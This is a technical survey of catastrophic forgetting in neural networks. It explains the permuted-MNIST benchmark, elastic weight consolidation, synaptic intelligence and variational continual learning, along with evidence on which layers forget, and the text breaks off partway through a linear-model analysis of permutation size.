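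They wanted to show that LWTA networks forget less. Their test errors on the digits 0 to 4, averaged over ten runs, were:

| Activation function | After learning 0 to 4 | After learning 5 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| LWTA | 1.55% | 6.12% |
| Rectifier | 1.30% | 16.63% |
| Sigmoid | 1.38% | 57.84% |

The confusion probably comes from another experiment in the same paper, on "permutation invariant MNIST". The phrase describes a method that ignores the arrangement of the pixels, so shuffling them would not affect it. The experiment has only one task and does not involve forgetting. Goodfellow and colleagues write that they designed the permuted pair themselves, so of the two papers, theirs deserves the credit.

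They also criticized *Compete to Compute* for using a single pair of tasks, one training algorithm and the same settings for every network. In their own experiment on the permuted pair, LWTA with plain SGD did worse than every other activation function except the sigmoid over most of the trade-off curve.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, extended the pair of permutations to a longer sequence to test elastic weight consolidation (EWC). EWC relies on the network being overparameterised, meaning that it has many more weights than it needs. Such a network has many solutions to each task, so a solution to task B probably lies close to the weights already found for task A. EWC searches for it by holding the weights that matter most for A near their old values.

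The method comes from a Bayesian argument, which treats training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. If A and B stand for the data of the two tasks and w for the weights, Bayes' rule gives

log p(w | A, B) = log p(B | w) + log p(w | A) − log p(B).

The first term on the right is minus the loss on task B, which the network can compute from the new data. The last term doesn't depend on the weights. All the information about task A is therefore in the middle term, the probability of the weights given A. If the network could store that distribution exactly, it would no longer need the old images.

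The exact distribution is far too complicated to store. EWC approximates it with a bell curve for each weight, centred on the weight's value at the end of task A. The curve is narrow for a weight with high Fisher information and wide for one with low. To estimate the Fisher information of a weight, the algorithm takes examples from task A, computes how fast the log probability of the label changes with that weight, squares the result and averages. The logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola, so the loss for task B becomes

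L(w) = L_B(w) + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (wᵢ − w*ᵢ)²,

where Fᵢ is the Fisher information of weight i, w*ᵢ is its value after task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts against the new one. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, stiffer for the important ones, hence "elastic". For a third task, EWC adds another set of springs.

A linear unit with two weights shows when this works. Suppose the unit has learned to map (1, 0) to 1 with weights (1, 0), and must now map (1, 1) to 0. Plain gradient descent lowers both weights by 0.5, so the unit's output on the first task falls from 1 to 0.5. But the second weight had an input of 0 in the first task, so its Fisher information is zero and EWC doesn't penalize changes to it. EWC ends with weights (1, −1), which solve both tasks.

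It does less well on the earlier example, in which the unit maps (1, 1) to 1 with weights (0.5, 0.5) and then has to map (1, 0) to 0. Both weights matter equally to the first task, so both have a Fisher information of 1. The second weight again stays at 0.5. With λ = 1, the first weight settles at 0.25, and the unit is off by 0.25 on each task. The weights (0, 1) would solve both tasks, but reaching them requires the second weight to rise as the first falls. Because the penalty applies to each weight separately, it penalises both changes even though they cancel out in the first task's output.

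Including the Fisher information for every pair of weights would fix this. The penalty would then depend only on the sum of the two weights, and its minimum would be at (0, 1). But a network with two hidden layers of 2,000 units has about 5.6 million weights, and so about 31 trillion pairs. Kirkpatrick and colleagues kept only one number per weight, so EWC's computing requirements grow in proportion to the size of the network.

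"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" first tested EWC on three permutations, using networks with two hidden layers of 400 units. With plain SGD, performance on the first task deteriorated as soon as training on the second began, and the third made it worse. With an L2 penalty that resisted changes to every weight equally, the network forgot much less of the first task but couldn't learn the second properly, because the penalty also held back weights that were unimportant to the first. With EWC, the network learned the new tasks and retained the old ones.

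"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" compared elastic weight consolidation (EWC) with dropout on ten tasks, because Goodfellow and colleagues had recommended dropout. The search for good settings covered 50 random combinations, with layers of 400 to 2,000 units. Dropout alone did not cope with the longer sequence, while EWC's error grew only modestly and its average accuracy after ten tasks was about 97%. This was the first good evidence that a network could learn a long series of permutations without storing old images, although the wide layers gave it a lot of capacity.

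Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested the importance estimates on a network that played the Atari game Breakout. As expected, random changes hurt its score less when they were concentrated on weights with low Fisher information. But changes that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher information, did as much harm as those concentrated on low-information weights. The researchers concluded that EWC overstates the certainty that some weights don't matter.

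### A replication in 2025

In July 2025, Loke, Quadri and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL published a replication under the same title as the original. Using three permutations, they confirmed the main result, that networks trained with EWC forgot less than those trained with plain SGD or a uniform L2 penalty, especially on the first task, though they learned later tasks slightly less well. The replication did not reach the accuracy of the original.

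EWC's advantage was smaller on ten permutations. With ten passes through the data per task, EWC was clearly better than SGD only on the first task. Averaged over all tasks, the two performed similarly because SGD had not forgotten much either.

Loke and colleagues suggest that the lower accuracy could come from less tuning, a different architecture, limited computing power or training tricks that the original paper did not disclose. Width may be enough to explain it, since their standard network had layers of 400 units, the original search went up to 2,000, and published scores for EWC rise steeply with width. They also added batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each layer, because they couldn't tell whether the original had used it.

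In the comparison on three permutations, SGD and L2 used a momentum of 0.6, meaning that each step includes 60% of the previous one, while EWC used none. At the same learning rate, this momentum makes steps in a steady direction about two and a half times as long. Some of EWC's advantage could therefore come from taking shorter steps.

The replication also exposed a problem with the original stopping rule for ten tasks, which measured error on held-out images from every permutation so far. When Loke and colleagues applied this rule, most tasks effectively got only two passes through the data. As the network forgot old tasks, this error rose, so the rule stopped training before the network had properly learned the new task. In the original experiment, the rule may have limited how well networks with dropout could learn, though it would also have reduced forgetting of the old tasks.

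High values of λ sometimes made training diverge. *Do Artificial Neural Networks Need Dendritic Nanotubes?* (2026) explains this kind of instability. When the penalty dominates, a gradient step without momentum multiplies a weight's distance from its old value by 1 − ηλFᵢ, where η is the learning rate and Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information. If ηλFᵢ is greater than 2, the weight overshoots further with every step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 10,000, this happens to any weight with Fᵢ above 0.2. So the method can fail because the penalty is too strong for the step size, even where the importance estimates are good.

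### Synaptic intelligence

EWC calculates each weight's importance after a task ends. In *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017) proposed tracking importance during training instead. Their method, synaptic intelligence (SI), estimates how much each weight contributed to the fall in the loss.

When a gradient step changes weight k by a small amount, the loss changes by about that amount times the gradient for weight k. SI multiplies the two at every step, adds up the products over the whole task and reverses the sign. The result, ωₖ, is the weight's share of the fall in the loss. If the steps are small enough, the shares of all the weights add up to the total fall.

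At the end of the task, SI divides each share by the square of the distance Δₖ that the weight travelled:

Ωₖ = ωₖ / (Δₖ² + ξ).

The small constant ξ prevents division by zero when a weight has hardly moved. SI adds up these values over all earlier tasks and puts a penalty on the next one:

L(w) = L_new(w) + c Σ Ωₖ (wₖ − w*ₖ)².

Here c sets the strength of the penalty, and w*ₖ is the weight's value at the end of the previous task.

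The division makes the penalty match how much the weight's change reduced the error. If the linear unit from before starts with weights (0, 0) and learns to map (1, 1) to 1, half the squared error falls from 0.5 to 0 as both weights rise to 0.5. Each weight's share of that drop is 0.25, so with ξ = 0, each has an importance of 0.25/0.5², or 1. If c = 1, moving one weight back to zero adds a penalty of 1 × 0.5², or 0.25, which equals that weight's share. EWC gives the same importances, and since SI also treats every weight separately, it would have the same trouble reaching (0, 1).

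SI adds very little computation, because training already computes the gradients and the steps. EWC needs a separate calculation after each task, which grows with the number of possible answers if the Fisher information is computed exactly. But SI tends to overestimate importance. The gradient from a small batch of examples is noisy, the step contains the same noise, and multiplying the two always adds a positive amount. Zenke and colleagues compensated with a smaller c, choosing 0.1 for permuted MNIST after a rough search on held-out data.

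Zenke and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 2,000 units on ten permutations, with 20 passes through each. Without the penalty, the network solved the latest task and quickly forgot the others. With it, accuracy on the first task remained high through the nine that followed, and the network did only slightly worse than one trained on all ten together. The results were comparable to those of EWC, whose curve they copied from the graph that Kirkpatrick and colleagues had published instead of running EWC themselves. The two experiments used the same type of test but different training, so a small difference between the curves would mean little.

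### Variational continual learning

*Variational Continual Learning* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2017) started from the same Bayesian argument as EWC but approximated the distribution during training. Variational continual learning (VCL) stores a mean and a variance for every weight. On each new task it adjusts both to fit the new data while keeping the distribution close to the previous one, and it needs no setting like λ to balance old against new. After ten permuted tasks, with two hidden layers of 100 units, VCL averaged 90%, compared with 86% for SI, 84% for EWC and 82% for an older relative of EWC called Laplace propagation, even though λ had been tuned extensively for the other methods. With 200 stored examples from each task, VCL reached 93%, and with 5,000 it reached 95.5%. *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* reached 93% without stored examples, chiefly by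 training for much longer, which suggests that training time alone can matter almost as much as the choice between VCL and SI.

### Why the test spread

By the end of 2017, EWC, SI and VCL had all been tested on ten permuted tasks, and Nguyen and colleagues had called permuted MNIST a popular benchmark. Authors usually take a sentence or less to explain why they chose it.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues mention its fixed difficulty, and add that each task still needs a different solution.

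Others choose permuted tasks because every task has the same ten answers. Shah, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Continual Learning via Drift-Plus-Penalty*, use them to study what happens when the inputs change but the labels do not. Nguyen and colleagues note that a single output head is enough for these tasks. In split MNIST, training a single head on 2s and 3s also teaches the network to stop answering 0 or 1, so Zenke and colleagues gave each split task its own head. But separate heads make remembering easier, and *Do Artificial Neural Networks Need Dendritic Nanotubes?* uses permuted tasks with a shared head for some of its experiments because they leave "substantial room for forgetting".

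Researchers also cite precedent as a reason for using permuted tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues attribute the scheme to earlier work, and Nguyen and colleagues say they used standard benchmarks where possible. With a shared benchmark, researchers can compare their results with published ones, as Zenke and colleagues did when they borrowed the curve for EWC. These comparisons are often weaker than they look because network sizes and numbers of tasks vary so much between papers.

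The test must also have caught on because it is easy to run, though this is an inference. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units has fewer than 90,000 weights, so training it takes little computation. Anyone who already has MNIST can create a new task without collecting, labeling or downloading anything. It is also practical to repeat such a small experiment many times with different settings, which Goodfellow and colleagues considered necessary for a fair comparison.

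The unlimited supply of tasks probably also helped make the test standard, at least for long experiments. Split MNIST has only five tasks of two digits each. CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, gives only ten tasks of ten classes, and even finer splitting would not produce a sequence of 500 tasks from either dataset.

It is harder to show that authors include permuted MNIST because reviewers expect it, since few would admit this in print, but there is some circumstantial evidence. *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* criticises permuted tasks as too easy for methods that protect weights, but still reports results on them. Shah and colleagues put their permuted-task results in the supplement and use photographs for the main comparison. Authors might do this with a test they feel obliged to run, but they might equally include it because it takes very little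 work.

### Permuted tasks in 2026

Researchers were still using permuted MNIST in late 2026, often as one test among several. *The geometry of forgetting and plasticity in continual learning* (November 2026) uses it as the primary benchmark. Its networks have three hidden layers of 2,000 units and learn thirty tasks. They train on one image at a time and make ten passes through each task's data, for 600,000 gradient steps per task. The study compares plain training, L2, EWC and a method called continual backpropagation. Unlike most earlier work, it gives each permutation its own output head and tells the network which one to use, so the tasks don't share output units.

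In October, *Probabilistic Multi-Source Data Selection via Learnable Categorical Priors* (2026) listed ten-task permuted MNIST among four standard benchmarks. It used only 1,000 images per task to test a way of summarising a dataset by selecting some of its examples.

*Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (March 2026) reports results that are hard to reconcile with those of 2016. After training on three permutations in turn, networks averaged 94.3% accuracy with SI, 80.3% with plain SGD and only 75.3% with EWC. EWC was worse than SGD on all three tasks, including the first. The paper's own method averaged 79.4%, better than EWC but slightly below SGD. Even on the task it had just learned, plain SGD scored only 83.5%, whereas a fully trained network would exceed 95%. The networks had probably not finished learning, in which case the ranking reflects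 each method's learning speed as much as its forgetting.

Some researchers have applied the method to other images. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) uses CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, and shuffles the pixels in a central square 16, 24 or 32 pixels wide. The largest square covers the whole image.

Other studies use permuted MNIST to measure plasticity. *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity* (2026) runs 500 permutations, with one pass through 10,000 images for each. *SingularClip* (2026) runs 100 and contrasts the test with one that keeps the images but gives them new random labels. According to the paper, a new permutation forces the network to relearn its entire representation, whereas new labels may only require changing the final layer.

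## Which layers are overwritten when the inputs change

A permuted task changes what each input unit represents but keeps the same ten output classes. Goodfellow and colleagues inferred in 2013 that networks adapt to this change mainly in their upper layers, because the first-layer weights of their best network looked unchanged afterwards. If they were right, a new permutation is also most likely to overwrite an old one in the upper layers. The algebra of a single gradient step also suggests this. The EWC and SI studies both measured how much permuted tasks share at different depths of the network.

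### How training on one example affects another

Take an old example A and a new example B, with losses L_A and L_B. A gradient step on B changes the weights by −η∇L_B. If the step is small, the loss on A changes by roughly A's own gradient times that change:

ΔL_A ≈ −η ∇L_A · ∇L_B.

Training on task B also improves performance on task A when the gradients for the two tasks point in similar directions, but worsens it when they point in opposite directions.

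The dot product adds up contributions from all the weights, so it splits into one term per layer. Suppose a layer receives the numbers h, and let δ list how fast the loss rises with the input to each of its units (the error signal). The gradient for the weight from input i to unit j is δⱼhᵢ. Multiplying the gradients of A and B weight by weight and adding the products gives

(h_A · h_B) × (δ_A · δ_B).

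Two examples interfere in a layer's weights only if both their inputs to that layer and their error signals overlap. Biases act like weights on an input that is always 1, so only the error signals matter for them.

The unit with two weights of 0.5 has learned to map (1, 1) to 1, so its error on that example is zero and the formula predicts no change in the old loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step towards mapping (1, 0) to 0 lowers the first weight to 0.45. The old output falls to 0.95, and the old loss rises by only 0.00125. The old example now has an error of −0.05, and the new one has an error of 0.45. The inputs have a dot product of 1, so the formula predicts that the next step will add 0.00225 to the old loss. The actual increase is 0.0033, because the step is not very small. The loss on a well-learned example therefore rises slowly at first, then faster once its output has moved.

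### Unrelated pixels and shared answers

For the first layer, h is the image itself. According to *Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport* (2026), the usual normalisation for MNIST subtracts a mean brightness of 0.1307 and divides by a standard deviation of 0.3081, on a scale from 0 to 1. These two numbers are enough to estimate how similar an image is to a randomly permuted one. The estimates below are calculations, not published measurements.

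Before normalisation, the dot product of the two images averages about 13, as in the earlier estimate, and the average squared length of an image is 784 × (0.1307² + 0.3081²), or about 88. Dividing the first by the second gives an expected cosine of about 0.15, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. This small overlap exists only because brightness is never negative. After subtracting the mean, the expected cosine is about 0, although individual pairs differ from it by a few hundredths. Normalising also changes the value of a black pixel to −0.42, so weights from pixels that are black in every image start to receive gradients.

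Deeper layers receive activations, which overlap more. In a wide, untrained network with rectifier units, random weights centred on zero and no biases, each layer turns a cosine of c into

c′ = [√(1 − c²) + (π − arccos c) × c] / π.

Completely unrelated inputs have a cosine of 1/π, or 0.32, after one hidden layer, because rectified activations are never negative and can't cancel. If the inputs start with a cosine of 0.15, it rises to 0.40 after one hidden layer and 0.54 after two. Training will change these values, but the overlap grows with depth even before training begins.

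The error signals overlap because the tasks share their output units. With the standard classification loss, the error signal at each output unit is the probability the network assigns to that digit, minus 1 if the digit is correct. Suppose a network has learned one permutation and, when given a 7 shuffled by a new permutation, assigns a probability near 1 to the digit 3. The error signal for this 7 is about +1 at the unit for 3 and −1 at the unit for 7. A 3 shuffled by the old permutation, which the network classifies correctly with 90% probability, has an error signal of −0.1 at the unit for 3 and about +0.011 at each of the others. The dot product of the two signals is about −0.11, so correcting the new 7 raises the loss on the old 3.

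The network probably gave the wrong answer because the new 7 produced much the same activations in the last hidden layer as old 3s do. If so, both factors in the formula are large at the output layer. Correcting the error shifts that layer toward classifying this pattern as a 7, which makes it worse at recognizing the old 3s. In the first layer, the interference is small however well the error signals match, because the pixels of the two images hardly overlap.

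The first layer can still be overwritten when the cosine is small. Training on one task can take tens of thousands of steps, and small effects may add up. Images from both permutations also use most of the same 784 inputs, so weight changes that suit one task will affect the other to some extent.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (2020) measured the overlap between the gradients of different tasks for the whole network. On permuted MNIST the overlap was very small, which the paper attributes to the lack of correlation between the tasks. The gradients were also unusually spread out, with fifty directions accounting for only 50% of their variance, compared with 81% for rotated digits and 72% for a sequence made from CIFAR photographs. This agrees with the estimate for the pixels, but we cannot tell from a total for the whole network which layers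 the remaining overlap is in.

### Fisher overlap at each depth

Kirkpatrick and colleagues asked whether a network trained with EWC uses separate weights for each permuted task or reuses the same ones. They used a deeper, narrower network than in their accuracy tests, with six hidden layers of 100 units, and trained it for 100 passes through each dataset. In one version they shuffled the central 8 by 8 pixels, about 8% of the image, and in the other the central 26 by 26, about 86%, which is all but a one-pixel border.

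For each task they computed the Fisher information of every weight and scaled the values to add up to 1. They then measured the distance between the two sets of values and subtracted its square from 1. With one value per weight, as in EWC, this overlap simplifies to

overlap = Σ √(pᵢqᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are weight i's shares of the total for the two tasks. If three weights have shares of (0.5, 0.5, 0) for one task and (0, 0.5, 0.5) for the other, the overlap is 0.5. It is 1 when the shares are identical and 0 when the tasks depend on entirely different weights.

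With the small square, the overlap was high throughout the network. With the large one, it was low in the early layers but still high near the output. Kirkpatrick and colleagues concluded that the network used separate weights for the two kinds of input but reused the later layers because the labels were the same.

The low overlap in the first layer comes partly from the data. The Fisher information of a first-layer weight is the average of squared pixel brightness times squared error signal. Shuffling the pixels moves the bright regions to different input units, so the overlap would fall even if the two tasks used every hidden unit equally.

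High overlap near the output does not show that those weights were overwritten. This network was trained with EWC's penalty and was supposed to retain both tasks, so the shared weights may have values that suit both. Fisher information measures how much a weight matters to each task, but two tasks that depend on the same weight can work with the same value or need it to move in opposite directions. Scaling the totals to 1 also removes information about how much a layer matters. Loke and colleagues repeated the accuracy experiments in 2025 but not the overlap measurement.

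### Which weights did the learning

Zenke and colleagues made a similar comparison both with and without protection, so their result is more informative about ordinary forgetting. They used SI's measure of importance, which is a weight's share of the fall in the loss during a task. In each of the network's two hidden layers, they computed the correlation between the weights' importances for each pair of permuted tasks. A high correlation means that the weights that contributed most to reducing the loss on one task also tended to do so on the other.

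In the first layer, the weights' importances were uncorrelated between tasks, with or without SI's penalty. In the second hidden layer, they were correlated when the network trained without the penalty, and the correlation grew as it learned more tasks. The penalty largely removed this correlation, which Zenke and colleagues thought was probably the cause of catastrophic forgetting.

That is plausible, and we would expect it from the interference formula. But SI's importances record only how much each weight helped with the task the network was learning at the time. They don't measure damage to earlier tasks, and the same weights could in principle contribute to two tasks without conflict. A more direct test would multiply each weight update on the new task by the gradient of the old task's loss, then add up the products for each layer. The totals would approximate each layer's contribution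 to the rise in the old loss. This test requires the old images, which is fine for an experiment but would defeat the purpose of SI as a method.

The results for the two protected networks seem to conflict, since EWC's later layers shared their important weights and SI's second hidden layer did not. Differences in how the two methods measure importance may explain this. Suppose a weight becomes useful during the first task and the penalty then holds it still. The network may rely on it heavily for the second task too, giving it high Fisher information for both. But because the weight hardly moves during the second task, SI assigns it almost no importance for that task. The networks also differed in size. SI's layers of 2,000 units had far more room to keep ten tasks apart than EWC's layers of 100 units had for two.

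### Freezing and resetting layers

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) changed one part of the network to see whether performance on the old task recovered, which neither of the other two papers did. They trained three types of convolutional network on five of the ten classes of photographs in CIFAR-10 and then on the other five, with a separate output head for each task.

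The researchers first compared each layer's activations before and after the second task, using a similarity score that ignores rotations and changes of scale. Most of the change was in the higher layers. Next, they froze the lowest layers during the second task, which barely affected how well the network learned it. Finally, after training networks on both tasks, they reset some layers to their values from the end of the first task. Resetting the highest layers restored much of the lost accuracy on that task, while resetting the same number of low layers restored much less.

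Ramasesh and colleagues also checked whether information about the first task survived inside the network. They trained a linear classifier on the internal activations of the network that had forgotten, and ran the same test on an untrained network as a control. Accuracy on the first task was:

| Network | Before forgetting | After forgetting | Linear classifier on its activations | Same test, untrained network |
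|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 86.9% | 47.5% | 80.2% | 44.7% |
| ResNet | 77.1% | 59.2% | 75.9% | 42.0% |
| VGG | 79.7% | 58.8% | 79.0% | 54.3% |

Most of the information was still there, and the new classifier relied more on earlier layers than one trained before the forgetting did. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* found a similar pattern in 2026. After a network's accuracy on its first task had fallen to zero, linear classifiers trained on each of its four blocks reached 67%, 66%, 60% and 47% accuracy, from the first block to the last. The network's original accuracy was about 55%, so the classifier on the first block did better than the network had. Results like these need a control, such as the untrained networks in the table, because a linear classifier can be fairly accurate even on activations that were not shaped by training on the first task.

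In these experiments the lower layers may have survived because the new task required little change to them. Photographs of trucks and frogs contain the same kinds of edges and textures, so features learned for one task are useful for the other. Images permuted in different ways share no such features. If the first layer survives a new permutation, the more likely reason is that the new updates hardly affect its response to the old images.

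Ramasesh and colleagues also tested a case where the labels stayed the same, as they do in permuted tasks. The network sorted photographs into broad categories whose members changed between tasks. For example, whales might replace dolphins among the aquatic mammals. The higher layers again changed most, but this may not hold for permuted tasks, because a whale looks much more like a dolphin than one permutation of a digit looks like another.

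Their theoretical model freezes all the layers below the last after the first task. As in the interference formula, the change in an old output then depends on the overlap between old and new features, multiplied by the new task's errors. They tested the model by rotating the second task's features until they barely overlapped with the first's. The last layer's weights still changed considerably, but the network forgot almost nothing, so the amount a layer's weights change is a poor guide to how much the layer forgets.

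### Evidence for the early layers

Three years later, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, reached the opposite conclusion with a similar pair of CIFAR-10 tasks. They divided a 19-layer network into lower layers, which build up features, and upper layers, which mainly compress them. After saving copies of both parts at the end of each task, they combined them in every possible way:

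| Lower layers from | Upper layers from | Accuracy on first task | Accuracy on second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task | First task | 92.0% | 56.8% |
| First task | Second task | 92.5% | 58.0% |
| Second task | Second task | 50.8% | 93.9% |
| Second task | First task | 50.7% | 93.7% |

Swapping the lower layers changed which task the network could do, but swapping the upper layers made almost no difference. Masarczyk and colleagues suggest that Ramasesh and colleagues got a different result because they used a network a quarter of the usual width, which left no spare upper layers. Ramasesh and colleagues had found that width hardly affected how much their networks forgot, but that doesn't show whether width affected where the forgetting happened.

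The result also depends on the tasks. When the two tasks had different numbers of classes, the upper layers were no longer interchangeable. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) repeated the swaps on datasets beyond CIFAR-10, with images of two sizes, and found that the upper layers were specific to their task. Putting the old upper layers back before fine-tuning recovered more performance on the first task than fine-tuning the lower layers alone.

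Permuted tasks always have ten classes, which would favour interchangeable upper layers. But the fully connected networks that Masarczyk and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 needed about four layers to build their features. Most networks for permuted MNIST have only two or three hidden layers, so they may have no purely compressive layers to swap.

*Does Continual Learning Equally Forget All Parameters?* (2023) offers another possible explanation for the freezing experiment. It argues that the lower layers were easy to freeze because the layers left free included the final one and many of the batch normalisation parameters, which it found to be the parts of the network most sensitive to a change of task. It found that early convolutional layers were sensitive too.

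Early layers seem to matter more when the inputs change in appearance. *Principles of Forgetting in Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2023) studied networks that label every pixel of a street scene, first in ordinary conditions and then in rain and at night. Like permuted tasks, this changes the inputs and keeps the labels. Batch normalisation layers store the average and spread of their inputs, which changed with the new conditions. When the researchers re-estimated these statistics one layer at a time, the first batch normalisation layer had the largest effect on forgetting. However, rain and darkness shift the overall brightness and contrast of a picture, while a permutation only rearranges its pixel values.

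### Sensitivity and movement

Some of this disagreement comes from treating two properties as one: how sensitive a layer is, and how far training moves it. Moser, Anwar and colleagues (2026), in *Layers Matter*, separate the two. They assume that the old task's loss is at a minimum, that weight changes are small, and that changes in different layers don't interact. Forgetting is then at most

½ Σ sₗ‖Δwₗ‖²,

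where ‖Δwₗ‖ is the distance that layer l's weights move and sₗ is the layer's sensitivity, the curvature of the old loss in its steepest direction.

In a ResNet-50 trained on a large set of photographs, the sensitivity was 3,167 in an early stage and 23.5 in the final layer. Moving the early weights could therefore do up to 135 times as much damage as moving the final ones the same distance. The first layer was also the most sensitive part of a vision transformer, a newer design that divides an image into patches. Moser and colleagues recommend protecting early layers strongly and letting later ones change.

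This is compatible with forgetting in the later layers if their weights change much more, or if the early weights change in directions that the old task doesn't depend on. The second possibility fits permuted tasks well, because the pixels of one permutation are nearly unrelated to those of another. The recommendation might not apply to permuted tasks, because a network can keep its early features when the tasks use photographs, but a new permutation may require the first layer to learn something new.

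Moser and colleagues also prove that the average Fisher information of a layer can badly misrepresent its sensitivity. For example, in the unit that maps (1, 1) to 1, each weight has an importance of 1, but moving both in the same direction changes the output most, and the curvature in that direction is 2. If the two weights affected the loss independently, they could have the same importances and a maximum curvature of only 1. In a layer with d weights, the discrepancy can reach a factor of d. The Fisher overlap that Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured has the same limitation, because it compares weights one by one rather than in combination.

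Depth may not be the best way to locate forgetting. Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked within each weight matrix for directions that stood out from what random weights would produce. Later training changed the strongest of these directions disproportionately. In tests on control, vision and language, undoing the changes that involved these directions restored more performance on earlier tasks than undoing an equal number of other changes.

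### The inference from 2013

The evidence from permuted tasks mostly supports what Goodfellow and colleagues suspected. Different permutations use different first-layer weights, and an unprotected network uses many of the same second-layer weights for all of them. But the original observation was a weak basis for their suspicion, because a first-layer change that suits a new permutation would look like scattered noise in the old pixel order, and a faint one would be easy to miss in a picture of the weights.

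A recent experiment shows that not all forgetting happens in the output layer. *The geometry of forgetting and plasticity in continual learning* gives each permutation its own output head. With plain training, later tasks send no gradient to the earlier heads, so any forgetting has to come from the hidden layers they share. As tasks accumulated, the output weights for each digit became less aligned with the average activations for that digit. The study measured this only at the last layer, so changes at any depth below it could have shifted the activations.

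Researchers could test the inference directly by resetting layers in a network that has learned two permutations. They would restore only the first layer to its values after the first task, then only the upper layers, and compare how much accuracy on the first task each reset recovers. None of the layer-resetting and layer-swapping studies described here used permuted tasks. Until someone runs this test, the case for the upper layers rests on which weights the tasks share, and the results of experiments on photographs are too mixed to settle the question.

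## How forgetting depends on the share of pixels permuted

Most permuted tasks shuffle the whole image, which makes them as unrelated as the method allows. Shuffling only a central square leaves the tasks partly alike. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used two sizes of square to see which weights the tasks shared. Goldfarb and colleagues measured forgetting across the whole range of sizes and developed an accompanying theory. They found that a large network forgets most when the square covers roughly half the image.

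### Permutation size

The permutation size is the side length of the shuffled square in pixels. At size 0 the second task is the same as the first, and at size 28 every pixel of an MNIST image can move. Changing the size alters how closely the tasks are related but not how hard each one is for a fully connected network that starts from scratch, because shuffling a square is still a permutation of the 784 pixels. With split tasks, difficulty can change along with similarity, because a pair of digits that is more like the previous pair may also be harder to tell apart.

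The number of shuffled pixels grows with the square of the side length, so the share of pixels shuffled is not proportional to size. Size 14 is halfway along the scale but shuffles only 25% of the pixels. Size 20 shuffles 51%, and size 24 shuffles 73%.

The share of pixels shuffled also understates how much of the digit moves. Each MNIST digit is scaled to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, so a shuffled square of that size covers about half the pixels but contains nearly all the ink. Enlarging the square to the full 28 by 28 mostly spreads the same ink over a larger area. The rough calculation that gave an expected cosine of 0.15 between an image and its fully shuffled version gives about 0.30 if all the ink stays within the smaller square. The tasks therefore keep growing less alike after the digit has become unrecognisable.

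Forgetting could be worst when the square of permuted pixels is of intermediate size, rather than when the tasks are least similar. At size 0 the two tasks are identical, so further training does no harm. As the square grows, the network makes more mistakes on the new task and has to change more to correct them. But a correction damages the old task only if the two tasks' gradients overlap, and the overlap shrinks as the square grows.

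### Two tasks in a linear model

Goldfarb and colleagues calculated forgetting for linear regression. The first task has p-dimensional inputs X and outputs y, which some linear model fits exactly. The second task keeps the same outputs but changes the inputs to XO, where O randomly rotates (and may reflect) a random m-dimensional subspace and leaves the remaining dimensions unchanged. This is a smoother version of shuffling some of the pixels and keeping the labels.

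Two numbers describe the problem. The first is α = m/p, the share of dimensions transformed, where m of the p dimensions are transformed. The tasks are identical at α = 0 and least similar at α = 1. The second is overparameterisation, β = 1 − d/p, where d is the rank of the data, or the number of independent directions they occupy. At β = 0, the data fill every dimension and only one set of weights fits them. As β approaches 1, the share of dimensions the data occupy approaches zero.

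The model starts with weights of zero and trains on each task until the loss reaches zero. Gradient descent on a linear model ends at the solution nearest to where it started, so the weights after the second task, w₂, are those that fit it with the least change from w₁. The first task's loss is then

‖X(XO)⁺X(I − O)w₁‖²,

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which finds the smallest weight change that produces a given change in the outputs. Reading from the right, X(I − O)w₁ lists the errors that the old weights make on the new task. Multiplying by (XO)⁺ gives the smallest correction, and multiplying by X gives the effect of that correction on the old task.

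Goldfarb and colleagues averaged this loss over all random transformations and took the worst case over all data of rank d. The average involves products of entries of random orthogonal matrices, for which exact formulas exist. Apart from a term that shrinks like 1/p, the result is

F(α, β) = α[2 + β(α³ − 6α² + 11α − 8) + β²(−5α³ + 22α² − 30α + 12) + β³(5α³ − 18α² + 20α − 6)].

In the worst case, the data are spread equally across all the directions they occupy, and F is the model's loss on the first task divided by the loss of a model that always outputs zero. An F of 1 means the model does no better on that task than if it had learned nothing, and an F of 2 means its loss is twice as high.

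At β = 0, the formula reduces to 2α, so forgetting rises steadily as the tasks become less alike. Each task has only one solution, so the model has to replace the old solution with its rotated version. On average, the transformed subspace contains a share α of the old solution's squared length. The rotation replaces that part with an unrelated vector of the same length, and the expected squared distance between two such vectors is twice their squared length.

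As β approaches 1, the formula becomes α²(1 − α)², which is zero at both ends and peaks at α = 0.5. A case with one training example per task shows why. The first task's input x has length 1, and the correct output is 1 for both tasks, so training from zero on the first task gives the weights w = x. The second task's input is the transformed version x′, and c is the dot product of x and x′. The model outputs c for x′, so its error is 1 − c. The smallest weight change that corrects this error is to add (1 − c)x′. The output for x then changes from 1 to 1 + c(1 − c), which gives a squared error of c²(1 − c)² on the first task.

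In high dimensions, the transformed part of x is nearly perpendicular to what it was before and the rest is unchanged, so the overlap c is close to 1 − α. Substituting this gives a damage of α²(1 − α)², which is the square of the product of the error on the new task and the overlap with the old one. If half the dimensions change, the error and the overlap are both 0.5, and the old output goes from 1 to 1.25.

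Between these extremes, the full formula gives:

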